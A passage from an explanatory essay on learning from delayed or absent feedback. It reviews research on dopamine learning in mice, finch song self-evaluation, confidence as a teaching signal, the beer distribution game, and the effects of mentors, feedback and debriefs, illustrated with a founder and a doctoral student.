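The amount a mouse learned from each reward rose in proportion to the gap between rewards, for gaps from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. Mice with a tenth as many rewards learned about ten times as much from each, so they needed the same total time to learn. The dopamine response to the tone developed in the same way. When the researchers used electric shocks instead of sugar, mice with gaps three times as long needed about a third as many shocks.

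Several control groups ruled out simpler explanations. Mice that got six rewards a day, one minute apart, learned no faster per reward than mice that got fifty at the same spacing, so the effect did not arise because six rewards a day are more exciting than fifty. Another group got chocolate milk during the ten-minute gaps between sugar rewards. These mice needed 12 sugar rewards instead of about 9, far fewer than they would have needed if the milk had counted fully as a reward of the same kind.

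In the test most relevant to a founder whose attempts mostly fail, rewards were rare but tones were frequent, and the mice still learned quickly from the rewards they got. Mice that heard a tone every minute but got sugar after only half the tones learned in 45 rewards, roughly half the usual number. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed by mice that heard a tone every ten minutes and were rewarded every time.

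Burke and colleagues see this as support for the theory that the brain learns by looking back from each reward. The same laboratory has proposed that the brain looks back over a shorter period when events come quickly and a longer one when they are sparse. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use this idea to explain their finding that dopamine rose steadily towards a reward only when the gaps between trials were short. If the same applied to people, someone who rarely gets results would look back further from each result and learn more from it.

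The evidence doesn't support extending the rule to eight years. The rule already failed when rewards came an hour apart, because mice needed 3.6 rewards and the pattern from shorter gaps predicted 1.3. The delay between tone and sugar was also always about a second, so even a mouse that waited an hour for its next reward had no long delay to bridge.

A brain that learns more from each result is still limited by the information the result contains. The mice had an easy question because sugar came only after the tone. The founder has to tell a strategy that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time. If she tries each once, adopts whichever succeeded, and tosses a coin if they tie, she will pick the better strategy 55% of the time, compared with 50% if she guessed. Drawing stronger lessons from rare events would make her more confident in her choice without making it more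 likely to be right.

### Memory and explicit causal models

People can remember a decision years later and reason about what it caused. Nobody has shown that mice can do this. When the hospital signs, the founder can recall the demonstration she gave fourteen months earlier. The demonstration is then present in her mind together with its result, like the flavour in the mouse's amygdala.

Experiments on this kind of learning cover hours and days. Zhang and Rottman (2023), in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, asked 200 people to imagine that they were taking a medicine that might worsen or relieve their pain. Once a day for 16 days, they learned through their phones whether they had taken it. Either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later, they learned whether they had pain. For half the participants, pain followed on six of the eight days with medicine and two of the eight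 without. For the other half, these numbers were reversed.

Longer delays slowed learning. In the second half of the study, people with longer delays relied less on whether they had taken the medicine when they guessed about pain. By the end, though, all four groups had learned the relation, and most measures showed no difference between them. They seem to have learned it without remembering each day in detail. When asked which pictures they had seen on the same day, they did only slightly better than chance.

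This is good evidence that a delay of most of a day need not prevent learning, but the task removed most of the credit-assignment problem. The researchers named the one possible cause in advance, and participants knew when the result would come. The effect was also very large. The formula for comparing two strategies gives about 12 days of each kind to tell 75% from 25%, not far from the eight participants had, while the founder needs 290 companies of each kind.

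A second possible cause makes the task harder. In *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, Rottman (2025) had people learn about two causes that tended to occur together, with one observation a day for 24 days. People could partly separate the two, as a statistician does by comparing cases where one factor varies and the other stays fixed, but not as well as they could have. They tended to underrate a weak cause when the other was strong. They had the same difficulties when they saw all the observations in quick succession, so spreading the observations over weeks was not the main problem.

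An *explicit causal model*, an account of what leads to what that a person can put into words, narrows down the possible causes of a result. Suppose the founder knows that hospitals set their budgets in autumn and that a purchase needs the approval of both the head nurse and the finance office. When a contract arrives in January, she can trace it to the nurses' trial in the summer, before the budget was set, and ignore the advertisement she ran in December. If a hospital refuses, she can ask which of the two approvals was missing and so learn more than the fact that it refused.

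With such a model, she also knows how long to wait for a result, and can use the delay as a clue to what caused it. Zhang and Rottman describe earlier experiments in which people who expected a long delay gave more causal credit to an action whose effect came late than to one whose effect came quickly.

She can also use the model before acting. She can imagine how a finance director would react to a five-year contract, then change the terms before anyone sees them. This takes almost no effort and gives an immediate answer, but it can only draw on what she already believes about hospitals, so she won't imagine a problem with the autumn budget if she has never heard of it.

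No experiment has assigned people different feedback and followed them through delays of several years. Judging from everyday life, people can almost certainly connect a decision with a result years later. It is much harder to establish how often those connections are correct, because people's explanations are usually the only record of what they learned.

### Simulated businesses

Simulation lets researchers compress months or years of business into an hour or two and compare people's decisions with good ones. The best-known example is the beer distribution game, which John Sterman analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each simulated week, they decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the beer takes at least four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs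 a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week.

Customers start by buying four cases a week. In the fifth week this rises to eight and stays there for the rest of the game. The retailer runs short and orders more, and when no beer arrives the next week, orders more again. Each player up the chain sees an exaggerated version of the increase, and orders at the factory peaked at 32 cases on average. Then all the beer arrives, and the players hold costly stock for weeks. The average team spent about ten times as much as a team following a good ordering rule would have.

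The players had plenty of accurate intermediate feedback, since they saw their stock and unfilled orders every week. Sterman's analysis of their orders showed that most gave far too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Their causal model left out the delay, so they took an empty shelf to mean that they had ordered too little, when enough was already on its way. Afterwards, many blamed wild swings in customer demand, although demand had changed only once.

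Each team in Sterman's analysis played only once, so the results show more about how people start than how much they can improve. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) used a simpler task in which one person managed a firm's stock. They varied the delay before a decision took effect and how strongly the player's own decisions affected later sales. Players fell further short of the best possible result as either increased, even though they had a description of how the firm worked, so knowing about a delay is evidently not enough to act on it well.

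The beer game's players read too much into their weekly feedback, but some learners get no intermediate feedback. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) studied this situation in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, using a computer model rather than human participants. Their simulated organisation has to find its way through a long series of steps, and only the last one is rewarded. Over repeated attempts, it gradually learns which intermediate positions are worth reaching.

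Feedback partway through a task can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose a task consists of ten choices with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences succeeds. A learner who gets no feedback until the end, and never repeats a sequence, will need about 512 attempts on average. If she can recognise the correct halfway point, she can solve each half separately, with 32 possibilities in each, and will need about 32 attempts in total. If she finds out after every choice whether it was right, she will make about five mistakes. At eight years per attempt, learning would take about 4,100 years with feedback only at the end and about 256 years with a recognisable halfway point.

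Denrell and colleagues likewise found that an organisation gains a lot from partial knowledge, such as recognising a few good positions along the way or knowing one roundabout route to the goal. They also found that this knowledge is fragile when different people hold different parts of it. If the person who knows the second half of the route leaves, knowing the first half becomes much less useful.

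*Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment* (Fang, 2012) tested the idea with human participants, combining a similar model with two experiments. It treats improvement on a task with many steps as a gradual spread of credit from the final result to the earlier steps. These studies make a convincing case that accurate intermediate feedback speeds up learning. But their players and simulated learners, unlike a founder, could make many attempts.

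### Feelings as a store of long-run value

Even for a person with a good causal model, reasoning through every consequence of a decision over eight years would take too long. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that feelings provide a shortcut. When an option resembles something that turned out badly before, the person feels uneasy, often before working out why. Damasio called this the *somatic marker hypothesis* because the feeling starts as a reaction in the body. In reinforcement learning terms, the unease would be the output of a value function.

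The best-known evidence is a patient Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a successful businessman before surgeons removed a brain tumour and damaged tissue at the front of his brain. Afterwards he still scored well on intelligence tests, but he could not keep to a schedule at work, lost his job, invested in bad ventures and went bankrupt. In the laboratory, he could think of many ways to handle a social problem and predict the result of each, but after one such session he said he still would not know what to do. He described his own misfortunes with almost no emotion.

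Elliot seems to have kept his causal model but lost whatever attaches value to its predictions. That fits Damasio's theory, but Elliot is only one case, and his brain damage may have impaired more than emotion.

To test the theory, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) designed a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but carry such large penalties that players lose an average of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but their penalties are smaller and players gain $250 over ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the second pair. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead and above the eyes, kept going back to the first pair.

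In a 1997 follow-up, Bechara and colleagues measured how much players' palms sweated. Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to draw from one. The patients did not sweat in anticipation, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were. The researchers concluded that feeling guides people towards long-run gain before they consciously know which choices are better.

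Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged this conclusion in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. The original study had asked players only broad questions, such as what they thought was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland asked for specific ratings and estimates for each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices. If they already knew which decks were better, we don't need an unconscious feeling to explain their choices.

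A simpler possible explanation for the patients' failure is that they had trouble changing their minds. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so a player has to abandon an early preference when the penalties begin. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people.

These criticisms weaken the claim that feelings hold information the person isn't aware of. Feelings may still help people act on what they know, which is closer to what Elliot had lost. The card game can't settle whether feelings reflect the value of results that are years away, because each penalty comes seconds after the card. If a feeling does reflect long-run value, it has to get that value from past results. The healthy players grew wary of the bad decks after paying several penalties within a few minutes.

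## Judging one's own work without outside feedback

The founder can reread her sales pitch as often as she likes, with almost no effort and years before anyone buys her company. If she judges it accurately, this kind of *self-evaluation* could greatly shorten the effective horizon.

She could compare her work with a *stored model of good work*, such as her memory of pitches that impressed her. She could rely on *confidence*, a feeling of being right that may come without reasons. Or she could make a *forecast* of the outcome, such as expecting the finance director to object to the price. She may well use all three at once, but they go wrong in different ways. Her stored model can be of the wrong thing, her confidence can grow without new evidence, and she learns little from a forecast unless she later checks it.

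### A finch grading its own song

A young male zebra finch learns his courtship song by copying an adult tutor, usually his father. He memorises the tutor's song by about 35 days of age, practises it from memory thousands of times, and settles on a final version at around 90 days. He can do all this practice alone in a soundproof box, long before he finds out whether the song attracts a mate.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) tested whether dopamine neurons take part in this self-evaluation. While 26 adult finches sang, a computer played 50 milliseconds of sound over one chosen syllable in nearly half of the renditions, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. Of the 125 neurons recorded, 17 responded. They fired 75% less on average just after a distorted syllable, and 77% more when the syllable was left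 undistorted. Recordings of the same sounds had no effect when the bird was not singing, so the neurons were not simply reacting to an unpleasant noise.

The response also depended on how often a syllable had been distorted. In ten birds, the team distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect about 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second, so clean renditions give prediction errors of 0.5 and 0.2. Firing rose by 67% and 22% after clean renditions, roughly in proportion to those errors. The dips after distorted renditions fit less well, since they were about equal for the two syllables. Dopamine neurons already fire slowly, which may leave little room for a bigger dip.

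The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that a finch compares its song with the memorised song it ultimately aims to match, and also with a prediction of quality based on recent practice. A founder who judged her pitches only against her recent ones would be pleased with any that was better than her last few, even if it was still poor.

Those finches had already finished learning. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young males from 61 to 100 days of age. Dopamine rose after renditions that came closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent attempts had (the original analysis used the previous 11), and fell after those that were further from it. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to change in whichever direction had brought more dopamine.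 An author correction later fixed a processing error in 15.9% of the audio data, and the conclusions did not change.

Kasdin's team measured how close each bird's song was to its own adult song, so a bird that steadily approached a bad copy of its tutor's song would count as improving. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, compared young birds' songs directly with their tutors'. In another part of the song-learning circuit, some neurons fired more, and others less, the closer a syllable came to the tutor's. Only about 5 to 11% of single neurons showed a clear relationship between firing and similarity to the tutor's song.

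Experiments that interfere with the dopamine signal suggest that it does teach the bird. According to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025), finches kept singing but almost stopped improving when researchers blocked dopamine in the song-learning region. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on young birds that had already heard their tutor. The researchers destroyed a small brain area that sends signals to the dopamine neurons. The birds still produced a normal range of sounds but copied the tutor poorly, so being able to sing and having heard a good example are evidently not enough. Damage to a neighbouring area had no such effect.

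Temporal-difference learning may be at work here too. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) analysed 7,029 renditions of the motif, a sequence about a second long that a finch repeats. As five young birds learned, the peak in dopamine moved from the end of the motif towards its start. Jeong and colleagues had looked for this kind of shift in mice and not found it.

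Xiao and Roberts also interrupted dopamine release in adult birds for a tenth of a second per song, over about nine days. The song deteriorated in seven of ten birds when the interruption came near the start or end of the motif, and in one of seven when it came in the middle. The deterioration often continued after the interruptions stopped, so the dopamine signal may have a function other than evaluating each attempt. The results do suggest that a skill needs maintenance even after it has been fully learned.

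### How a brain could build the error signal

None of these experiments explains how a brain uses a remembered song to grade singing. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose in *Correctness is its own reward* that a single circuit both remembers the tutor's song and grades the bird's own singing, by learning to cancel out the tutor's song.

In their computer model, the circuit receives both the tutor's sound and a signal from a brain area that will later drive the young bird's singing. This signal marks the current position in the song as the bird listens. Connections to and from inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, grow stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. After many repetitions, the inhibition at each moment roughly offsets the tutor's sound at that moment, so the output neurons stay almost silent.

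Later the bird sings alone, and the inhibition still follows the tutor's song. Where the bird matches it, the output neurons stay quiet. Where the bird sings something else, part of the sound is left over and the neurons fire. The amount of firing is the error, and a simulated learner can use it in place of a reward:

δ = −c r̄ − V

new μ = μ + α δ (a − μ)

new V = V + α δ

- r̄ is the average firing of the output neurons during a syllable, and c is a constant that sets the scale.
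- V is the score the learner expects for that syllable. Scores are negative, and zero would be perfect.
- a is what the learner just sang, and μ (mu) is its current habit.
- α is the learning rate.

Suppose a stands for pitch alone. The learner usually sings the syllable at 500 hertz and expects a score of −4. This time it sings at 520 hertz and scores −3, so δ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit moves to 502 hertz and the expected score to −3.9. If the attempt had scored −5, the habit would have moved to 498 hertz.

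Unlike the general temporal-difference rule, this rule has no term for the value of the next situation. Each syllable is graded as soon as the bird sings it, so credit doesn't have to pass back from the end of the song or from a successful courtship. The simulated learner matched a tutor's song within 2,500 attempts, but its task was easier than a real bird's because it only had to mix ready-made components of sound, not control breathing and vocal muscles.

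Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches, made while noise covered half of the syllables and again after the birds were deafened. The version that learned through inhibitory neurons fit the recordings best. This makes the mechanism plausible, but nobody has yet observed a young bird's brain building its error signal this way.

The model also shows that the standard comes from the tutor. The circuit learns to cancel whatever song it hears, good or bad. When Gong and colleagues disrupted the part of the network that stored the tutor's song, the lowest error shifted away from that song and towards silence. A learner using this signal would have steadily reduced its error while its song grew less like the tutor's.

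Real finches also have a prior. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Mind the gap*, reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learn their foster parents' syllables but space them with their own species' timing. A father has also found a mate while singing his song, so the young bird gets some outcome feedback through its choice of model. The founder gets less of this feedback if she doesn't know what happened to the companies whose pitches she admires.

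### Confidence as a teaching signal

People also improve at tasks for which they remember no example. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016), 29 women judged the tilt of faint striped patterns that flashed up for a tenth of a second amid visual noise. They rated their confidence before each answer, and nobody ever told them whether they were right. During training, the contrast they needed to answer correctly about 80% of the time fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. They improved only at the kind of judgement they had practised, and the benefit was still detectable ten weeks later.

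The researchers propose that confidence takes the place of reward. A *confidence prediction error* is the difference between how sure a person feels now and how sure she has felt on average. When it is positive, the brain strengthens the connections that produced the perception. In brain scans, activity followed this error in the striatum and midbrain, which also respond to reward prediction errors. The women whose striatal activity followed it more closely tended to learn more. The correlation was modest (0.40) in the left striatum, and weaker and not statistically significant in the right.

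These women could learn from their own confidence because their accuracy rose steadily with it, from near chance when they felt unsure. Each flash also gave them new evidence about the world, and their confidence partly reflected how clear that evidence was.

In *The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022), 64 people tried to learn which of five symbols paid the most money. At first, they saw what each choice had earned. Then they made 5 to 15 choices without seeing the results, though they would still receive the money later. During this stretch, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not change. They also tended to make the same choices more consistently, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

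The model that best fitted their choices is a small change to ordinary reward learning:

new v = v + γ (c − c̄)

Here v is the value a person puts on the option she chose, c is her confidence in the choice, and c̄ is her average confidence across all recent choices. γ sets how strongly confidence affects value and is not a discount factor here. Ptasczynski and colleagues are cautious about the exact mechanism. Rival models made similar predictions, people's direct ratings of the symbols did not change as expected, and the winning model predicted a slight gain in accuracy that did not occur.

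The rule can make a learner more confident in a mistaken belief. Suppose the founder has two ways to open a sales email. After a few early replies, she believes that opening A gets a meeting 55% of the time and opening B 45%, but the true rates are the reverse. She then writes a series of emails, choosing A every time, and hears nothing back. Let her confidence be the gap between the two estimates, her usual confidence be 0.05, and γ be 0.5.

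| Email | Confidence in A | Confidence prediction error | New estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.113 | 0.669 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.169 | 0.753 |

By the fifth email her confidence has tripled to 0.30, though she has learned nothing about hospitals. If her usual confidence rose too, each step would be smaller, but as long as she kept choosing A, only replies from hospitals could lower her estimate. The finch avoids this problem because it compares each attempt with a song that its own practice doesn't change.

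### Forecasting the result before it arrives

Forecasts are useful because an outcome can contradict them. They also help a person decide what to learn from the outcome. Suppose the founder gives a demonstration and the hospital turns her down. Her sales strategy may be wrong, or the strategy may be sound and she botched the demonstration. If the software crashed and she left the meeting expecting a refusal, the refusal gives her little reason to change the strategy. She has more to rethink if she left sure that the demonstration had gone well.

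In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (2021), Frömer, Nassar and colleagues asked 40 people to press a button after a set interval without telling them how long it was. After each press, participants estimated how early or late they had been, rated their confidence in that estimate, and then saw the true error. Each person did this about 250 times.

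Most people's estimates were more accurate when they felt more confident, and those whose confidence tracked their accuracy most closely learned the interval faster. A simulated learner also learned fastest when it could distinguish errors in execution from errors in its belief about the interval, and had an accurate estimate of how reliable that distinction was. In the human data, good self-judgement could be a result of fast learning as well as a cause, and both improved with practice. Good self-judgement seems to help people learn more from each result, which would be valuable to someone who gets only five. But everyone in the experiment saw the true result within seconds, so the experiment can't show what happens when results never come.

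Keeping records during practice may help in a similar way. In *Developmental phases in self-regulation* (1997), Zimmerman and Kitsantas taught 90 high-school girls to throw darts. Some aimed for the highest score, some concentrated on the steps of a good throw, and some began with the steps and switched to the score once the steps came easily. The girls who switched ended up most skilled, and those who aimed only for the score did worst. Some girls in these groups also recorded their scores or the steps they had missed as they practised, and this improved their throwing further.

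The records helped the dart throwers with credit assignment by linking a bad throw to a missed step. They did not replace outcome feedback, because the girls could always see where the dart landed. As with the finch, the standard came from outside, because the researchers had taught the girls what a good throw consists of.

### How accurately professionals rate themselves

Doctors make many judgements that nobody checks, so researchers have often studied how accurately they assess themselves. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as a test or an observer's score. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 found little, no or an inverse relationship between the two, and the other seven found a positive one. In several studies, the doctors who rated themselves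 least accurately were the least skilled or the most confident.

This is strong evidence against trusting professionals' ratings of their own skill, but weaker evidence against learning from self-evaluation, because most such studies compare doctors with one another. A doctor who overrates every case by the same amount will look overconfident next to her colleagues, yet she may still know which of her cases went better. The constant error cancels out when she compares her own cases, as it did for the founder who was overconfident by 0.3 at every stage. Frömer and colleagues found that people could judge one of their attempts against another to a useful degree. But their task was pressing a button at the right moment, and much less is known about how well doctors or founders rank their own decisions.

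### A researcher judging a draft

A finch memorises its tutor's song before most of its practice. A doctoral student, however, has to write papers while she is still learning what makes a good one, so her drafts and her standard for judging them may both be wrong.

Even an unreliable standard can produce fast progress. Suppose the student tries 100 changes to a draft, half of which would improve it by one point and half of which would worsen it by the same amount, and she keeps the ones she likes. If she judges 60% of the changes correctly, she keeps 30 good ones and 20 bad ones, and the draft gains 10 points. At 90% it gains 40 points, at 50% it gains nothing, and at 40% it loses 10. She can do this in a week, without waiting for a reviewer or for the five years it may take to learn whether the topic was worthwhile.

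Her accuracy will also vary with the kind of change. She may be right about 80% of changes to the logic of her argument, where she can check whether one step follows from another, but only 40% of changes to how boldly she states her findings, because the papers she admires exaggerate theirs. Each round of revision then improves the argument and makes the claims worse. Rereading the draft after a week can correct judgments affected by a passing mood, but it won't correct the standard she judges by, and neither will more practice at applying that standard. AI systems that grade their own work face the same difficulty.

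In the model of Gong and colleagues, the circuit first becomes more sensitive to mismatches in general, and the point of lowest error settles on the tutor's song only later. If people learn standards for judging their own work in a similar order, which nobody has tested, a student would find fault with her drafts before she could tell which faults mattered.

She can test part of her standard by writing down forecasts. If she predicts that reviewers will object to the small sample and they object to the choice of question, she learns something about reviewers within months. Reviewers can be wrong, but their objections at least don't come from her own taste. She will find it hardest to judge alone whether the question deserved five years of work. She has to rely on people who have seen such a question through to its end, because she never has.

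## Learning from mentors, teachers and colleagues

A doctoral student's adviser may have watched forty students go from a first idea to the careers that followed. He can read her proposal and tell her the question is too narrow in ten minutes, but he is drawing on results that took thirty years to come in, and she benefits from them without waiting for her own.

Learning from a mentor's judgment can take far fewer examples. The founder would need about 290 companies of each kind to find out for herself that selling to large hospitals succeeds 30% of the time and selling to small clinics 20%. Suppose an experienced investor already knows this, and likes 80% of the plans that start with large hospitals but only 20% of those that start with clinics. By the same formula, the founder could detect this preference by showing the investor about seven plans of each kind, which she could do in a month.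 But she would have learned what the investor likes, and would have to trust that the investor is right.

### What a mentor supplies

Mentors pass on their judgement in at least four ways, some much faster than others. The most obvious is *evaluation*. An adviser can return a marked-up draft within days or frown at a bad idea within seconds. The student learns how good her work is, but not always what would have been better.

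Demonstration can provide some of the feedback that learners lack when results take years. If a student sits beside her adviser while he answers a hostile reviewer, she can compare each sentence he writes with the one she would have written. She gets feedback every minute or so, and he doesn't have to evaluate her work. But she doesn't see the options he rejected without mentioning them.

A mentor can correct many future decisions at once with an *explanation*. Telling the founder that hospitals set their budgets in autumn takes five seconds, and she might otherwise lose a year's sales before working it out. She still has to apply the advice before anyone can tell whether she understood it.

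The fourth is *choice of problem*. An adviser who steers a student towards one question out of ten may save her from a five-year mistake before she has done any work. But this teaches her slowly, because she gets perhaps one such decision in a doctorate and never learns how the other nine questions would have turned out. If he instead asks her to propose a question every week and tells her what is wrong with it, she gets about fifty lessons a year in choosing.

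### Guessing the master's next move

Chess students learn far more from a master's game when they try to choose each move before seeing it. The student covers the upcoming moves in the game's record, decides what she would play, then uncovers the master's move and compares it with hers. If she skips the first ten moves of a forty-move game, she gets feedback on thirty decisions in an hour or two.

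A student who plays a game herself gets one final result, a win, draw or loss, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. If she instead follows a master's game and thinks before each turn that the master is equally likely to choose any of four moves, seeing the actual move gives her two bits, or 60 bits over thirty moves. This is information about what a master would do, which is not quite the same as what wins.

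When a chess student guesses a master's move and gets it wrong, sometimes her move was just as good, and sometimes the master blundered. She can check with a computer program that plays better than any human, but founders have nothing like that. The exercise also shows her only positions that masters get into. After her own mistake, she may face a position no master would have reached, and her practice will have done little to prepare her for it.

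The same exercise is possible in slower work if somebody has kept good records. An investor's files might hold 200 old business plans, with the decision on each. At ten minutes a plan, the founder could guess all 200 decisions in about 33 hours. If the files also show what became of the companies, she can look for cases where the investor was wrong. The rejected companies would be the hardest to learn from, because one that failed may have failed for lack of the investor's money. Investors also don't always write down their real reasons.

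### Mentors and research careers

The best evidence on mentors comes from science, where dissertations record who supervised whom and later publications show how the students fared. Students of eminent scientists tend to do well, but this proves little about how much the mentors helped, because good students seek out good mentors. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* describes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Most had been selective about their mentors, and many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them had won the prize.

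Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate what mentors teach from their ability to attract good students. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize, and they counted only the winner's students who had graduated before the prize. Mentors with equal reputations should attract equally good students, so any difference in how the students fared should come from a skill that the future winner already had but nobody had yet rewarded.

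The future winners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjustment for other differences between students and mentors, the odds were 2.1 and 1.4 times as high. The adjustment may go too far, because it holds constant how often other scientists cited the student, which a good mentor could have increased.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of students had been alike. Both groups found first jobs at universities of nearly the same rank, and IQ scores for a sample of them did not differ. For about ten years after graduation, the future winners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37. They then overtook the others, so judging these mentors by their students' first decade would have meant picking the wrong ones.

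The matching works only if students can't see the hidden skill, and Zuckerman's interviews suggest that some can. Students may also affect whether their mentors win prizes, since a student who becomes famous for extending her mentor's ideas makes the mentor more likely to win. The results were nearly the same when the comparison included only students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, but those students had more time to become famous before it was awarded, so the problem remains.

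*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) has a stronger design, because an outside event changed the mentors after many of the students had started. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. These professors had produced 47% of the field's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost none. Most of those dismissed soon left the country, so they could hardly have kept supervising their students unofficially.

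Waldinger followed all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured faculty quality by citations to professors' earlier work, then compared how students' results changed in departments where the dismissals had lowered that quality with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. The results of Göttingen's students fell after 1933 relative to those of other departments. Göttingen had always attracted better students, so that cannot explain the fall, and neither can policies that affected every university alike.

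| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are big, and some took decades to appear. According to Times Higher Education, students of highly cited supervisors suffered most. The disruption of losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation is unlikely to explain all of the harm, because the comparison also includes departments where the dismissed professors were less productive than those who stayed. Students could still change universities, and the average student did so about once, so some selection may have returned after 1933.

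Neither study can separate the effect of learning a mentor's judgement from the effect of the mentor's connections. A professor in exile could no longer recommend a former student for a chair in Germany, and a future prizewinner probably knows people who sit on prize committees. Ma and colleagues think the students learned things that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem or respond to reviewers, but they did not measure this tacit knowledge. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi adds that people pass on such knowledge best face to face.

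The benefit of good colleagues seems to change over a career. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* used the same dismissals to study the professors who remained, and found that their output depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their department. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, and found that a scientist's postdoctoral mentor mattered more than their doctoral mentor. So scientists apparently go on learning from others well after their formal training, though in this study better students may have found better postdoctoral mentors.

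### When feedback helps and when it harms

Careers reflect the combined effect of everything a mentor does, but experiments can isolate the effect of feedback. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. However, it made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

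On average, it did not matter whether the feedback was good news or bad. *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a shorter article, suggests that where feedback directs a person's attention matters more. If a student's adviser tells her that she is brilliant, or that she will never make a scientist, her attention shifts from the work to herself. If he tells her that her second experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, she thinks about the experiment. Indeed, both praise and destructive criticism produced smaller gains than feedback without such personal cues.

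Feedback also helped less when a task was complex or unfamiliar, and the work of founders and doctoral students is both. Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with goals set beforehand, which keeps attention on the task. For example, the student and her adviser might agree that the next draft should answer one particular objection, and then discuss only whether it does.

Later reviews also find that the effect varies widely. CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, cites a synthesis of 23 meta-analyses by the education researcher John Hattie, which found a higher average benefit of 0.73 standard deviations. But CEBMa warns that the results depend heavily on circumstances.

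Better performance isn't always evidence of learning. A student who accepts all her adviser's corrections will submit a better paper, whether or not she could write the next one alone. Kluger and DeNisi focus their explanation mainly on motivation and largely leave aside how feedback affects learning.

### Structured debriefs

In a *debrief*, or after-action review, people go back over a recent event and work out for themselves what to do differently. The US Army has used the method for decades. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists the usual questions: what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve.

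In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, which puts the average person who had one ahead of about 75% of those who did not. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real tasks. To count as a debrief, a session had to involve participants actively, discuss specific events, aim to improve rather than assign blame, and use more than one source of information. Being told by a coach how to improve or keeping a diary did not count.

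*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations across measures that included knowledge, attitudes and performance. Debriefs worked better with an objective record of the event, such as a video. Teams did best when they led their own discussion, but QIC-WD notes that individuals reviewing their own performance gained more when an expert led the review. This may be because a person working alone doesn't know what she missed.

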